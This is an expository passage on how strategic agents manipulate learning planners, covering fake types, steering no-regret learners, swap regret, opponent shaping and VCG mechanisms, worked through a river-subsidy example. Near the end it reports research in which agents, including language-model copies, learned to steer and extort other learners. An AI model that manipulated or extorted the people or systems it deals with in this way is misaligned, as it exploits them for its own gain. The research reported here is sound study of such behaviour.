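A leader may get only its maximin payoff when the follower pretends to have different payoffs. In a security game, a defender spreads its guards over several targets and an attacker then chooses where to strike. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) summarises an earlier result that, under mild assumptions, the attacker in these games always does best by pretending to have payoffs that make the game zero-sum, as if it wanted whatever hurts the defender most. The defender prepares for such an enemy and gets only its maximin payoff. The result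 doesn't hold in every Stackelberg game, so in others the leader may get more than this even when the follower chooses its best pretence.

### A small example

*Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) shows how a follower can mislead a leader that simply learns which of its actions gives it the highest payoff. Each cell of the paper's example lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

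| | Follower plays $b_1$ | Follower plays $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays $a_1$ | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Leader plays $a_2$ | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

An honest follower answers both actions with $b_1$. The leader finds that $a_1$ gives it 0.3 and $a_2$ gives it 0.2, so it settles on $a_1$ and the follower gets 0.1 a round. A manipulative follower answers $a_1$ with $b_2$. This lowers its own payoff by 0.05 each time, but it makes $a_1$ appear to give the leader only 0.1. The leader then settles on $a_2$, and the follower gets 1 a round.

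The leader gets 0.2, its maximin payoff in this game if it doesn't randomise. By the usual measure it has no regret, because $a_2$ is its best action given how the follower responds. But in every round it gets a third less than it would with an honest follower.

By the same reasoning, the follower can bring about an outcome if, for each of the leader's other actions, the leader prefers that outcome to the worst the follower could do in reply. Three of the four cells pass this test. The exception is $a_1$ with $b_2$, where the leader gets 0.1 and would do better by switching to $a_2$. Yu and Chen's algorithm for the follower checks the outcomes in order, starting with the one that gives the follower the highest payoff, and stops at the first that passes.

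The follower gives up reward for this kind of manipulation only when the leader tries one of the punished actions, so it loses almost nothing once the leader has settled. In a synthetic game with five actions for each player and random payoffs between 0 and 1, the manipulative follower earned about 0.22 more per round than one that best responded. When the follower had to learn both players' payoffs from noisy rewards, the advantage was about 0.3.

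Keeping its payoffs secret may not protect a planner from manipulation. Yu and Chen argue that a follower that sees only its own rewards cannot manipulate and should best respond. But *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* describes a patient follower that explores the leader's payoffs until it has learned the best manipulation. Hill Farm needed even less information than that. It only had to know that the planner sets a high rate when a reading is low.

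### Setting terms that nobody wants to imitate

A leader that expects followers to imitate other types can account for this when it sets the terms. In the model of Gan and colleagues, the leader commits to one strategy for each type it might infer, and the follower then decides which type to act like. The leader therefore has to choose these strategies together.

In the river scheme, an honest Hill Farm earns €10,000 a year at €2,000 a tonne. If it acts like Marsh Farm at a rate of $p$, it cuts $p/400$ tonnes at a cost of $100\,(p/400)^2$, so it earns

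$$\frac{p^2}{400}-100\left(\frac{p}{400}\right)^2=0.001875\,p^2.$$

This exceeds €10,000 once $p$ is above about €2,309. The planner can therefore offer farms it classes as high-cost up to €2,309 a tonne without tempting Hill Farm to act like one. Marsh Farm then cuts 5.8 tonnes, well short of the ten the planner wanted but more than the five it would cut at €2,000. To keep farms honest, the planner gives up most of the benefit of personal rates.

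This calculation assumes that the planner knows both possible costs and only has to find out which farm has which. It also assumes that the planner will keep to the menu after Hill Farm has revealed its cost, a promise that the planner in Freixas and colleagues' model cannot make.

### What it costs to pretend

The game of Güçlü and colleagues makes it possible to work out both the price of pretending and the damage. When their parameter $\beta$ equals 1, the costs of the leader and the follower are

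$$c_L=(\zeta-u-v)^2+2u^2+v^2,\qquad c_F=(\zeta-u-v)^2+v^2.$$

This can be read as a shared job whose size $\zeta$ is the follower's private type. The leader does $u$ of the job and the follower does $v$, and both dislike leaving any of it undone. The leader also wants to limit both players' effort, while the follower wants to limit only its own.

In general the leader's rule depends on the follower's action, but not when $\beta=1$. The leader then does a fifth of what it believes the job $\zeta$ to be, so $u=z/5$, where $z$ is its estimate. The follower's best response is $v=\zeta/2-z/10$.

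If the leader's estimate of the follower's type is right, the leader does $0.2\zeta$ and the follower does $0.4\zeta$. The follower's cost is then $0.32\zeta^2$ and the leader's is $0.4\zeta^2$, the lowest the leader could achieve even if it controlled both actions. But the follower's cost would fall to zero if the leader did the whole job. For that to happen, the leader would have to believe the follower's type was $5\zeta$, and the leader's own cost would then be $2\zeta^2$.

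Now suppose that the leader explores for some rounds, averages what it sees, and then commits to its estimate for 25 times as long. This schedule is an illustration, worked out from Güçlü and colleagues' formulas. If the follower adds $m$ to each action that the leader explores, it pays an extra $2m^2$ in that round. The leader's estimate rises by $2m$, because an honest action rises by only half a unit for each unit of type. For each round of exploration, the part of the follower's cost that depends on $m$ is

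$$2m^2+25\times 0.02\,(\zeta+2m-5\zeta)^2=2m^2+2\,(m-2\zeta)^2,$$

which is smallest at $m=\zeta$. The leader comes to believe $3\zeta$. In each committed round it does $0.6\zeta$ of the job, and its cost doubles to $0.8\zeta^2$. The follower's cost drops from $0.32\zeta^2$ to $0.08\zeta^2$. Noise in the observations averages out and does not change the best $m$.

The follower's best distortion depends on how long the leader commits:

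| Committed rounds per round of exploration | Added to each explored action | Type the leader infers | Leader's cost per committed round | Follower's cost per committed round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.08\zeta$ | $1.15\zeta$ | $0.40\zeta^2$ | $0.30\zeta^2$ |
| 5 | $0.33\zeta$ | $1.67\zeta$ | $0.44\zeta^2$ | $0.22\zeta^2$ |
| 25 | $\zeta$ | $3\zeta$ | $0.80\zeta^2$ | $0.08\zeta^2$ |
| 100 | $1.6\zeta$ | $4.2\zeta$ | $1.42\zeta^2$ | $0.01\zeta^2$ |

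When the leader commits for only as long as it explored, the follower gains little from the distortion. The leader can also rule out types it considers impossible, so a follower whose true type is near the upper limit has less room to exaggerate.

### Manipulation budgets

Real agents may be unable or unwilling to distort their behaviour without limit. Güçlü and colleagues represent this with a manipulation budget $C_T$, a cap on the expected total of $Dm^2$ over $T$ rounds, where $D$ is the constant that sets the cost of distortion (2 in the example above). They prove that the best worst-case regret the leader can achieve, compared with knowing the type from the start, grows in proportion to

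$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T,T\}\}.$$

The $\log T$ term in the regret comes from noise alone. The rest grows with the follower's budget, but never faster than $T$, because the leader's estimates stay within a fixed range and a sensible follower won't give up more through distortion than it could gain.

The proof of the lower bound uses two follower types that are close together. If the leader could tell them apart accurately without losing much, one type would gain by copying the other, because the leader would reliably respond to the copy as if it were real. The more accurately the leader tells the types apart, the more a follower gains from imitation, so no learning rule can do well against both. The argument holds even if the follower's choices are only approximately optimal.

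A simple rule achieves the best rate. The leader keeps a running average of everything it has seen, corrected for its own influence on the follower, and never stops updating. The leader doesn't need to know the follower's budget.

Continuing to learn helps the leader a lot when the follower's budget is modest. With $T=10{,}000$ and $\beta=1$, if the leader explores for 100 rounds and then commits, the follower's best distortion is about $1.6\zeta$ in each of those rounds. Over the remaining 9,900 rounds, the leader loses about $10{,}100\zeta^2$ compared with knowing the truth. If it had kept averaging, the same early distortion would have faded from its estimate, and it would have lost only about $100\zeta^2$ over those 9,900 rounds. Committing early leaves the leader vulnerable even to a follower with a small budget, because its estimate then depends entirely on a short period.

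Continued averaging doesn't protect the planner if the follower's budget grows in proportion to $T$, because the follower can keep up the distortion. The analysis takes the budget as given. Hill Farm has no obvious budget limit, since it recovers the cost of a false reading within a year. A planner that relies on agents having small budgets needs a reason to believe they do, such as thin profit margins or a real chance of detection.

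### When manipulation helps the leader

Güçlü and colleagues also construct a case in which a little manipulation reduces the leader's regret. They set $\beta=1.5$ and give the leader a crude estimation rule that uses only the latest observation and omits a scaling factor. Without manipulation, the leader's estimate averages 46% of the true type. The follower wants the leader to believe its type is $3\zeta$, so it pushes the estimate upwards, towards the true type.

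With a budget of 0.0003 a round, the average estimate rises to about 48% of the true type and the leader's regret falls. With a budget of 0.01, the estimate is closer still, but the distorted actions harm the leader more than the better estimate helps. By the paper's formula, manipulation can reduce regret by at most about 0.3% in this example, while a budget of 0.01 raises it by almost 6%. At $\beta=2$, manipulation hurts the leader even at small budgets. A planner that noticed its bias would do better to correct it.

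### The gain and the cost of imitation

Araldo and colleagues think that earlier work makes imitation look too easy. They describe it as assuming that the follower reports a false profile, the leader believes it at once, and the follower then behaves as it likes. This is somewhat unfair to models of imitative deception, in which the follower has to behave consistently with the type it imitates. But those models do largely leave out how long the leader takes to learn the follower's type and how often it gets the type wrong along the way.

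In their own model, the regulator pays $y$ for the greener option, and people choose partly at random. Someone with profile $k$ picks the green option with probability

$$p_k(y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_k-b_k+y)/\theta}},$$

where $a_k$ is the value of the green option to that person, $b_k$ is the value of the alternatives, and $\theta$ measures the randomness. The regulator offers each person the payment set for whichever profile makes their past choices most likely.

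Consider someone with the greenest profile, 0, who acts like profile $r$. Araldo and colleagues split the advantage in each round into two parts:

$$\Delta U_r=GM_r-CM_r.$$

The gain from manipulation, $GM_r$, comes from the better offers that the regulator makes to someone who looks like profile $r$. The cost of manipulation, $CM_r$, arises because the imitator chooses the green option less often than it would like. At a payment of $y$ this cost is

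$$CM_r(y)=\big[p_0(y)-p_r(y)\big]\,(a_0+y-b_0).$$

The imitator pays this cost from the first round, before the regulator has changed its offer at all. The gain builds up only as the regulator learns, and in round $t$ it is at most

$$GM_r^t\le R_r\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(t-1)\,IE_r}.$$

Here $R_r$ is how much more the largest payment is worth to the imitator than the smallest, given how rarely it picks the green option. $IE_r$ measures how strongly a single choice separates the two profiles, using the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) across the payments on offer. If the smallest possible cost exceeds this bound, manipulation cannot be profitable.

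Araldo and colleagues conclude that a regulator can benefit from being unsure about people's profiles, but this depends on the source of the uncertainty. If the regulator sees less of what people do, imitators give up as much as before and convince it less. But if two profiles are hard to tell apart because the people behave alike, imitators also give up little. For nearly identical profiles, the loss from imitating and the bound on the gain shrink at the same rate, so the number of rounds for which the bound rules out manipulation stays about the same.

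### Cyclists who pretend to be drivers

To test the theory, Araldo and colleagues simulated a cycling subsidy using records of Londoners' trips from 2012 to 2015. They fitted three profiles to the data, favouring cycling, public transport and driving. The regulator's best payment per bike trip was zero for the cycling profile, 15p for the public transport profile and 91p for the driving profile. They chose the weight on public spending so that the highest payment would match one in a Norwegian field experiment.

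Araldo and colleagues simulated a manipulator who is a keen cyclist, valuing a bike trip 36p above the alternatives and cycling on 52% of trips without any payment. They simulated 18 trips 100 times, with a regulator that accepts whatever profile the traveller claims and with one that has to learn from the traveller's choices.

| Regulator | Profile imitated | Gain over 18 trips | Cost over 18 trips | Net |
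|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the claim at once | Public transport | £1.47 | £0 | £1.47 |
| Believes the claim at once | Driving | £10.04 | £0 | £10.04 |
| Learns from choices | Public transport | £0.36 | £3.34 | −£2.99 |
| Learns from choices | Driving | £0.49 | £3.36 | −£2.87 |

A traveller can profit from pretending to be a different type if it only has to claim to be that type, but it loses money if it has to act like one. The regulator's slow learning is only a small part of the reason. A traveller that acts like a driver cycles on fewer than 5% of its trips even when the regulator offers 91p, so it collects about 4p a trip. On the published figures, the better offer is worth at most 4.7p a trip to this traveller, while acting like a driver costs it at least 17p. Imitation would therefore be unprofitable however long the scheme ran, although the general bound rules out profitable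 imitation only for the first 25 trips.

Their imitator also uses the same false profile on every trip. Araldo and colleagues defend this by arguing that people don't plan like optimisers. That is reasonable for commuters, but less so for firms or for software agents trained to maximise a long-run reward.

A traveller that planned ahead could do slightly better in the same simulation. After one trip without the bike, which costs it 36p, driving becomes the most likely profile, and the regulator offers 91p for cycling on the next trip. The traveller then cycles, collects the money and finishes 55p ahead of someone who cycled both times. Repeating this isn't worthwhile, because the traveller would have to refuse the bike three more times to get another offer of only 15p.

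So even a planner of this kind gains very little in London, mainly because the payments are small. The 91p offer raises the share of trips that driving-oriented travellers make by bike from 3.75% to 4.76%. Across all three profiles, the payments raise cycling's share of trips by less than half a percentage point.

A scheme that changed behaviour more would also be more tempting to game. On the same figures, the regulator would have to pay about £12 a trip to get driving-oriented travellers to cycle on half their trips. A keen cyclist that convinced the regulator it was driving-oriented could then cycle on half its trips, as its false profile requires, and be about £6 a trip better off than if it had been honest. Hill Farm could keep up its pretence just as easily once it had the higher rate.

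## Steering the planner's update rule

To pass for a high-cost farm, Hill Farm has to cut like one all year, but it can earn more if it knows how the planner updates the rate. Suppose the planner pays for every tonne all year but recalculates the rate only from June's reading, assuming that the farm cuts at the same pace in the other months. Hill Farm cuts at half its best pace in one June, which costs it about €208, a twelfth of what pretending all year would cost. The planner concludes that the farm has high costs and raises the rate to €4,000 a tonne. After that, the farm cuts at Marsh Farm's pace every June and at its own best pace, twice as fast, for the other eleven months. It earns about €39,200 a year, compared with €10,000 if it is honest and €30,000 if it pretends all year.

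The farm's behaviour over the whole year fits no type. Hill Farm has simply worked out which June reading produces which rate, and it picks the reading that suits it. If $u(x,p)$ is its payoff from cutting $x$ at a rate of $p$, and the planner's rule turns a reading of $x$ into a rate of $r(x)$, the farm solves

$$\max_x\; u\big(x,\,r(x)\big).$$

An agent that plans against the planner's known learning rule is solving the leader's problem in a Stackelberg game, so it becomes the leader in practice, even though the planner wrote the payment scheme.

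### Who leads when both sides learn

Models of strategic classification usually treat the decision-maker as the leader. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of play depends on which side updates faster. Their running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers write emails that get past it. If the company retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the clicks they get that week depend on the retrained filter, so they do best by sending emails that steer the retraining toward a filter that suits them.

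They prove that the side that updates much more slowly ends up leading. The faster side has time to settle on its best response between the slower side's moves, so the slower side can choose its moves with that response in mind. The proofs assume a wide gap in speed and agents whose average regret per round, measured against the best fixed action in hindsight, shrinks to zero. The ride-hailing drivers who logged off together led in this sense, because the surge algorithm responded to them within minutes.

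So a planner that updates frequently gives its agents the lead. Losing the lead cost the river planner a lot of money, but following isn't always worse than leading. Zrnic and colleagues describe a planner that predicts an outcome from features that applicants can shift to get a higher prediction. Suppose there is only one feature, its true effect on the outcome is 1, and applicants can shift it by up to 2 units.

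| Who leads | Shift the applicants choose | Weight the planner gives the feature | Applicants' gain in score | Planner's error beyond noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the planner leads, the applicants take the published weight as given and shift as far as they can, so the planner has to set a very low weight. When the applicants lead, they know that more shifting would lower the weight, so they stop at 1, and both sides do better than when the planner leads.

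The result assumes the applicants act together. A single applicant among thousands can't change the retrained weight, so it has no reason to hold back. Agents lead only when they coordinate, as the drivers did, or when one of them, like Hill Farm, is large enough to affect the planner's data by itself.

### Beating a planner that has no regret

A planner can also lose the lead because of the kind of algorithm it uses. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies two players who choose at the same time in each of $T$ rounds. The learner follows a no-regret algorithm, whose regret against the best fixed action in hindsight grows more slowly than $T$. The optimizer knows both sides' payoffs and plans its whole sequence of actions. In this section, the learner stands for the planner and the optimizer for the agent.

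Their benchmark is the agent's Stackelberg value $V$, the most the agent could earn per round as the leader, by committing to one fixed mixture of actions while the planner best responds to it. Against any no-regret planner, the agent can secure almost $V$ per round by playing that mixture, adjusted slightly so that the planner has only one best response. The planner's regret rises whenever it does anything else, so it must play that response in nearly every round.

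Against many common algorithms, the agent can do better than $V$. Let $\sigma_i(t)$ be the total that action $i$ would have earned the planner up to round $t$. A planner is mean-based if, for some tolerance $\delta$ that shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows,

$$\sigma_i(t)<\sigma_j(t)-\delta T\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[\text{the planner plays } i]\le\delta .$$

A mean-based learner hardly ever plays an action whose past payoffs are clearly worse than another's. One example is multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that chooses each action with probability proportional to an exponential of its past payoffs.

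Deng and colleagues give a game in which this habit greatly reduces the planner's payoff. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first and the planner's second, and 0.02 stands for a small number that depends on $\delta$.

| | Planner plays Left | Planner plays Mid | Planner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Agent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The agent wants to play Bottom while the planner plays Right, which would give it 2 a round, but it can't get this from a fixed mixture. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the planner's best response is Mid, and the agent loses 2 a round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 against Right and gets 0 against Left. The most it can get by committing to a fixed mixture, its Stackelberg value, is therefore 0.

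The agent instead plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. Take 1,000 rounds and a planner that always picks the action with the highest total so far. These are the planner's running totals:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | −500 | 0 |
| 510 | 0 | −490 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −490 | 0 | 0 |

For the first 500 rounds the planner plays Left and the agent earns nothing. When the agent switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within ten rounds and the planner moves to Right. Mid is now the planner's best response, but its cumulative payoff starts 500 behind and takes the entire second half to catch up. The agent earns 2 per round for about 490 rounds. In general the agent earns about $T$ in total, so its advantage over its Stackelberg value grows in proportion to the length of the game.

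The planner's long memory is a disadvantage here. The running average protected the leader in Güçlü and colleagues' game only because the follower had a limited budget for distortion. The agent in this game has no such limit, and spends half the game building up a record that it then exploits.

### Swap regret

The usual measure does not reveal that the planner did badly. It ended with a total of 0, and no single action would have earned it more than 0 over the 1,000 rounds, so it has no regret against the best fixed action. But in each of the 490 rounds when it played Right, Mid would have earned it 1. Swap regret takes account of such losses. If the planner plays $i_t$ in round $t$, and action $i$ would have paid it $r_{i,t}$, its swap regret is

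$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_{\pi(i_t),t}-r_{i_t,t}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is any rule that replaces each action with another wherever the planner used it. The rule "play Mid instead of Right" gives 490, almost half of $T$.

Deng and colleagues prove that if the planner's swap regret grows more slowly than $T$, the agent can earn at most $VT$ plus an amount that also grows more slowly than $T$. Across the rounds in which the planner played a given action, the agent's actions form a mixture, and low swap regret means that the planner's action was close to a best response to that mixture. The agent therefore did no better in those rounds than if it had committed to the mixture, which earns it at most $V$ a round.

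A planner can get this protection fairly easily, because Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. If the planner has only two actions, such as accepting or rejecting an applicant, any no-regret algorithm already has no swap regret. In both cases the planner remains the follower, and the agent still earns its Stackelberg value but no more.

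### What the agent has to know and compute

Steering is harder for an agent that doesn't know the planner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that differ only in the planner's payoffs. For any method the agent uses, some no-regret planner keeps it below its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. Knowing something about the update rule can remove this obstacle. For example, if the planner uses a standard gradient method with known step sizes, the agent can use a small share of the rounds to estimate the planner's payoffs and then steer it, leaving a margin for error. Hiding its goals therefore probably doesn't protect a planner well if it uses a well-known algorithm with published settings.

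Even an agent with full information may be unable to find its best plan. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always find a sequence of actions that comes within a certain fixed loss per round of the best one, even if the agent can randomise in every round. Earlier work by Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman covered only planners that use multiplicative weights and agents that don't randomise. The new proof covers every fixed deterministic mean-based planner whose tolerance shrinks fast enough.

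The proof turns a graph problem into a game in which the agent "activates" points of the graph and later "harvests" a reward from them. If it activates two connected points, the planner moves to actions that limit the reward. Playing nearly as well as possible then requires finding a large set of points with no connections between them, which is a well-known hard problem. The difficulty disappears in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. There, an agent that best responds to the planner's current mixture in each round earns a total within the planner's regret of the best possible.

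This hardness doesn't protect a planner much. In the hard games, the number of actions can grow with the length of the game. The proof also concerns near-optimal plans, while an agent needs only a profitable one. Switching from Top to Bottom halfway through takes no computation, and an agent that knows the payoffs can use routine linear programming to find the commitment that secures $V$.

### Agents that learn to steer

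The agent in these proofs is given a plan, but researchers have also trained agents to discover such plans themselves, which they call opponent shaping. An early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA, 2018), predicts the other player's next learning step, so it has to know that player's learning rule. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS; Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removes this requirement. M-FOS treats each full game as one move in a larger game. After every game the other player updates, and M-FOS chooses its own strategy for the next one. It is trained to maximize its total reward over 100 updates, so it can learn to accept a loss now for a gain many updates later.

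"Model-Free Opponent Shaping" tests its method, M-FOS, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each round, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Two ordinary gradient learners averaged −1.98 each, close to the −2 of constant mutual defection. Against one of these learners, M-FOS averaged −0.51, better than mutual cooperation, while the learner averaged −2.14, worse than if it had always defected. M-FOS copied the learner's last move until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between defecting and a form of extortion. The learner's updates were too small to keep up with these changes.

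The extortion resembles a strategy that Press and Dyson described in 2012. The extortioner's responses to the other player's moves tie their payoffs together, so the other player gains by cooperating more, but the extortioner gains even more. M-FOS found an approximation of this strategy on its own when it played against a learner that could see M-FOS's next strategy and best respond to it.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, averaging −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. The learned planners from Baumann's group and Yang's group also look one learning step ahead, which probably doesn't protect them from an agent that looks a hundred steps ahead. The evidence is mixed, though. In a game of chicken, where both players suffer a large loss if neither swerves, LOLA beat M-FOS by going straight early on. M-FOS won only when the researchers also let it learn its opening strategy.

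In these small games, M-FOS could see the other player's full strategy, but a farm could not see a planner's. In the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and lose points when the other takes their coins, M-FOS saw only past behaviour. It still scored about 44 to its opponent's −25, while two ordinary learners scored about 4 each.

To steer another player's learning, an agent must remember what happened before that player's last update. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) tests this in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins 1 if the coins match and the other wins 1 if they differ. An agent with a long memory averaged 0.9 a round against a learner, while one that saw only the previous move averaged about zero. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents trained against ordinary learners again learned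 to extort them, using strategies close to those Press and Dyson described.

Language models can learn to do this too. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, to play repeated games by writing a single letter for each move. One copy updated after every episode of 20 rounds, while the other, the shaper, updated only after five such episodes and had a running count of past outcomes in its prompt. When neither copy was a shaper, they settled on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper steered the other copy into outcomes that the shaper could exploit in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken. In games where the players' interests overlapped, shaping led to more cooperation.

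The opponents in these experiments were players in small games, not planners that set taxes or subsidies. A planner that updates by gradient steps learns the same way, so agents may well be able to steer it too. But to learn how, an agent has to train across many of the planner's updates, as agents did in all these experiments but not in the AI Economist.

### Can a planner learn from a strategic agent?

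A planner may not be able to learn anything useful from watching agents who can steer what it learns. Researchers have reached conclusions on this that appear to conflict.

Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Is Knowledge Power?*, let each side choose an algorithm to play a long repeated game for it, and study equilibria in the choice of algorithms. The agent knows the game's payoffs, while the planner has only an imperfect signal about them. They prove that an equilibrium always exists in which the agent earns its Stackelberg value. In the one they construct, the agent plays its best commitment in every round and the planner uses a no-swap-regret algorithm. But in some cases no equilibrium gives the planner the Stackelberg value it could expect if it knew the payoffs, even when its signal is almost always right.

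The proof uses two games in which the planner's payoffs are the same but the agent's differ. A planner that knew which game it was in would aim for a different outcome in each. The agent prefers the first game's outcome in both, so in the second game it acts as if it were in the first. The planner may still find out which game it is in, but in equilibrium it can't use that knowledge to reach its Stackelberg value, because the agent would then have done better to hide the information. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the planner can reach its Stackelberg value if it learns from an outside source that becomes more accurate over time. In the river scheme, that might mean paying engineers to estimate the farms' costs.

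Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* They start from a well-known negative result about pricing. When a seller repeatedly offers an item to one patient buyer whose value for it never changes, the seller cannot do better than charging the same price every time, because the buyer can refuse to buy in order to bring later prices down. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be 8, 35 or 96. The best fixed price is 96, which earns 32 a round on average, and no rule that reacts to past refusals earns more.

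Small changes to the game can make learning worthwhile. Suppose the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61, and there are two rounds. The best fixed policy is a lottery over 22 and 61 with an average price of 35, which the buyer accepts or refuses before seeing the result. It earns 23.3 a round. The seller earns 26.2 a round by charging 61 first and offering the lottery only after a refusal. A buyer with a value of 96 gains 70 over the two rounds by accepting 61 each time, but only 61 by refusing the first offer and waiting for the lottery. It therefore accepts, and the seller learns from a refusal that the buyer's value is not 96. When the price was 96, this buyer had nothing to lose by refusing.

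With three rounds, the same buyer would refuse once and gain 122 instead of 105, so a planner also has to avoid using what it learns too early. For this reason, the planner in Albert and colleagues' general proof plays its best fixed strategy in every round but the last, then changes it only if the agent has consistently behaved like one of a particular group of types. An agent outside the group would have to act against its own interests in every earlier round to gain in a single round, so in a long enough game it doesn't imitate them.

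This works when some group of types responds to the best fixed strategy differently from all the others, and the planner would prefer to treat that group differently. Albert and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, randomly generated games become more likely to meet this requirement as the number of types grows. In simulations, 33 to 73% of random games with two types met it, as did 60 to 99% of those with five. These figures measure how often the planner can gain, not how much. The policy used in the proof acts on the information only in the last round, so its average gain per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Other policies may gain more.

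The two results are compatible because they use different benchmarks. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the planner sometimes does worse than one that knows the payoffs, while Albert and colleagues show that it usually does better than one that plays the best fixed strategy. Albert and colleagues' planner also announces its whole policy in advance and is certain to keep to it, whereas in the 2024 model each side's algorithm has to be a best reply to the other's. A government that can't bind its successors can't commit in this way, so it faces the ratchet effect again.

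Subsidy schemes probably resemble the pricing problem more than the average random game. Paying a farm to cut nitrogen is like pricing with the buyer and seller swapped, and every farm would like the planner to overestimate its costs. In a random game, different types want different things from the planner, so many have no reason to imitate each other. In the calculations on holding out, a fixed offer likewise beat one that rose after refusals when the agents looked ahead.

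## Lying to a planner that asks

The keen cyclist in the London simulation lost money by acting like a driver, but it would have profited if it could have just claimed to be one. An agent can make a false claim without changing how it acts, so a planner that asks agents for their costs or values has to make the truth the most profitable answer. In economics, a mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports into decisions and transfers. It is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

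### The revelation principle

In theory, a planner can achieve any equilibrium outcome of an indirect scheme by asking agents for their types instead, under rules that make honesty an equilibrium. Economists worked out this result, called the revelation principle, in the 1970s.

Two bidders compete in a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays its own bid. Their values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Each does best to bid half its value if the other does the same, so a bidder with a value of 80 bids 40. If the auctioneer instead asks for values and promises to enter a bid of half the reported value for each bidder, a bidder that reports 80 still gets a bid of 40. If it reported 60, it would get a bid of 30, which it could have made in the original auction but chose not to. The same reasoning works for any scheme, because the planner can always promise to play each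 agent's own strategy for it.

The planner has to keep that promise. If the auctioneer collected the values and then charged the winner its full value, bidders would start to understate their values. The principle also doesn't identify the best scheme or rule out other equilibria in which agents lie.

### Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

Between 1961 and 1973, Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out payments that make honesty the best choice whatever the other agents report. Suppose a third farm, Ridge Farm, joins the river scheme, and each farm can cut either ten tonnes or nothing. This costs Hill Farm €10,000, Ridge Farm €15,000 and Marsh Farm €20,000. The planner wants twenty tonnes, so it needs two farms. It asks all three for their costs, picks the pair with the lowest reported total, and pays each farm in the pair

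$$p_i=C_{-i}-(C-\hat c_i).$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is farm $i$'s reported cost, $C$ is the pair's total reported cost, and $C_{-i}$ is the lowest total the planner could get without farm $i$. The payment is the amount by which the other farms' costs would rise if farm $i$ dropped out.

| Farm | True cost | Cheapest pair without it | Cost of the other farm in the pair | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
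| Hill | €10,000 | €35,000 | €15,000 | €20,000 | €10,000 |
| Ridge | €15,000 | €30,000 | €10,000 | €20,000 | €5,000 |
| Marsh | €20,000 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

If Hill Farm reports €18,000, it still receives €20,000. If it reports €21,000, the planner picks the other two farms and Hill Farm loses its profit. Marsh Farm could get picked by reporting €14,000, but it would then receive €15,000 for work that costs it €20,000.

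To see why truth is best in general, subtract the farm's true cost $c_i$ from its payment. Its profit is

$$C_{-i}-(C-\hat c_i+c_i).$$

The farm's report can't change $C_{-i}$. The bracket is the total cost of the pair, with the farm's true cost in place of its reported one. The farm therefore earns most when the planner picks the pair with the lowest such total, which the planner does when the farm reports its true cost.

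The planner pays €40,000 for cuts that cost the farms €25,000. It pays the extra €15,000 because it doesn't know their costs, and the amount depends on the cost of Marsh Farm, which it turns down. If Marsh Farm's cost were €60,000, the planner would pay €120,000 for the same twenty tonnes. If Marsh Farm didn't exist, the planner couldn't replace either of the other farms and would have to set its own price ceiling.

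### Where the payments fail

The payments protect the planner against any one farm, but not against farms that act together. Marsh Farm earns nothing by being honest, so it can report €50,000 without losing money. Hill Farm and Ridge Farm then receive €50,000 each, and the three can share the extra €60,000. The software bidders that paid each other to bid zero in second-price auctions exploited the same weakness.

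A limited budget can give farms a reason to lie. Even if every farm reports honestly, a planner with €28,000 could cover the true costs but not the payments. If it scales both payments down to €14,000, Ridge Farm loses €1,000, so it would rather overstate its cost and let Marsh Farm take its place.

When the agents are supposed to pay, the planner can end up with too little money. Suppose three farms could share a settling pond that costs €9,000 and is worth €4,000 to each of them. The pond is worth building because its total benefit is €12,000. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rules, each farm pays only the part of the cost that the other two farms' benefits don't cover, which is €1,000. The planner collects €3,000 and has to find the other €6,000. Economists have proved that no strategyproof mechanism can always both choose the best project and balance its budget. A fixed fee for every farm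 would close the gap without affecting the reports, but a farm with little use for the pond would refuse to join.

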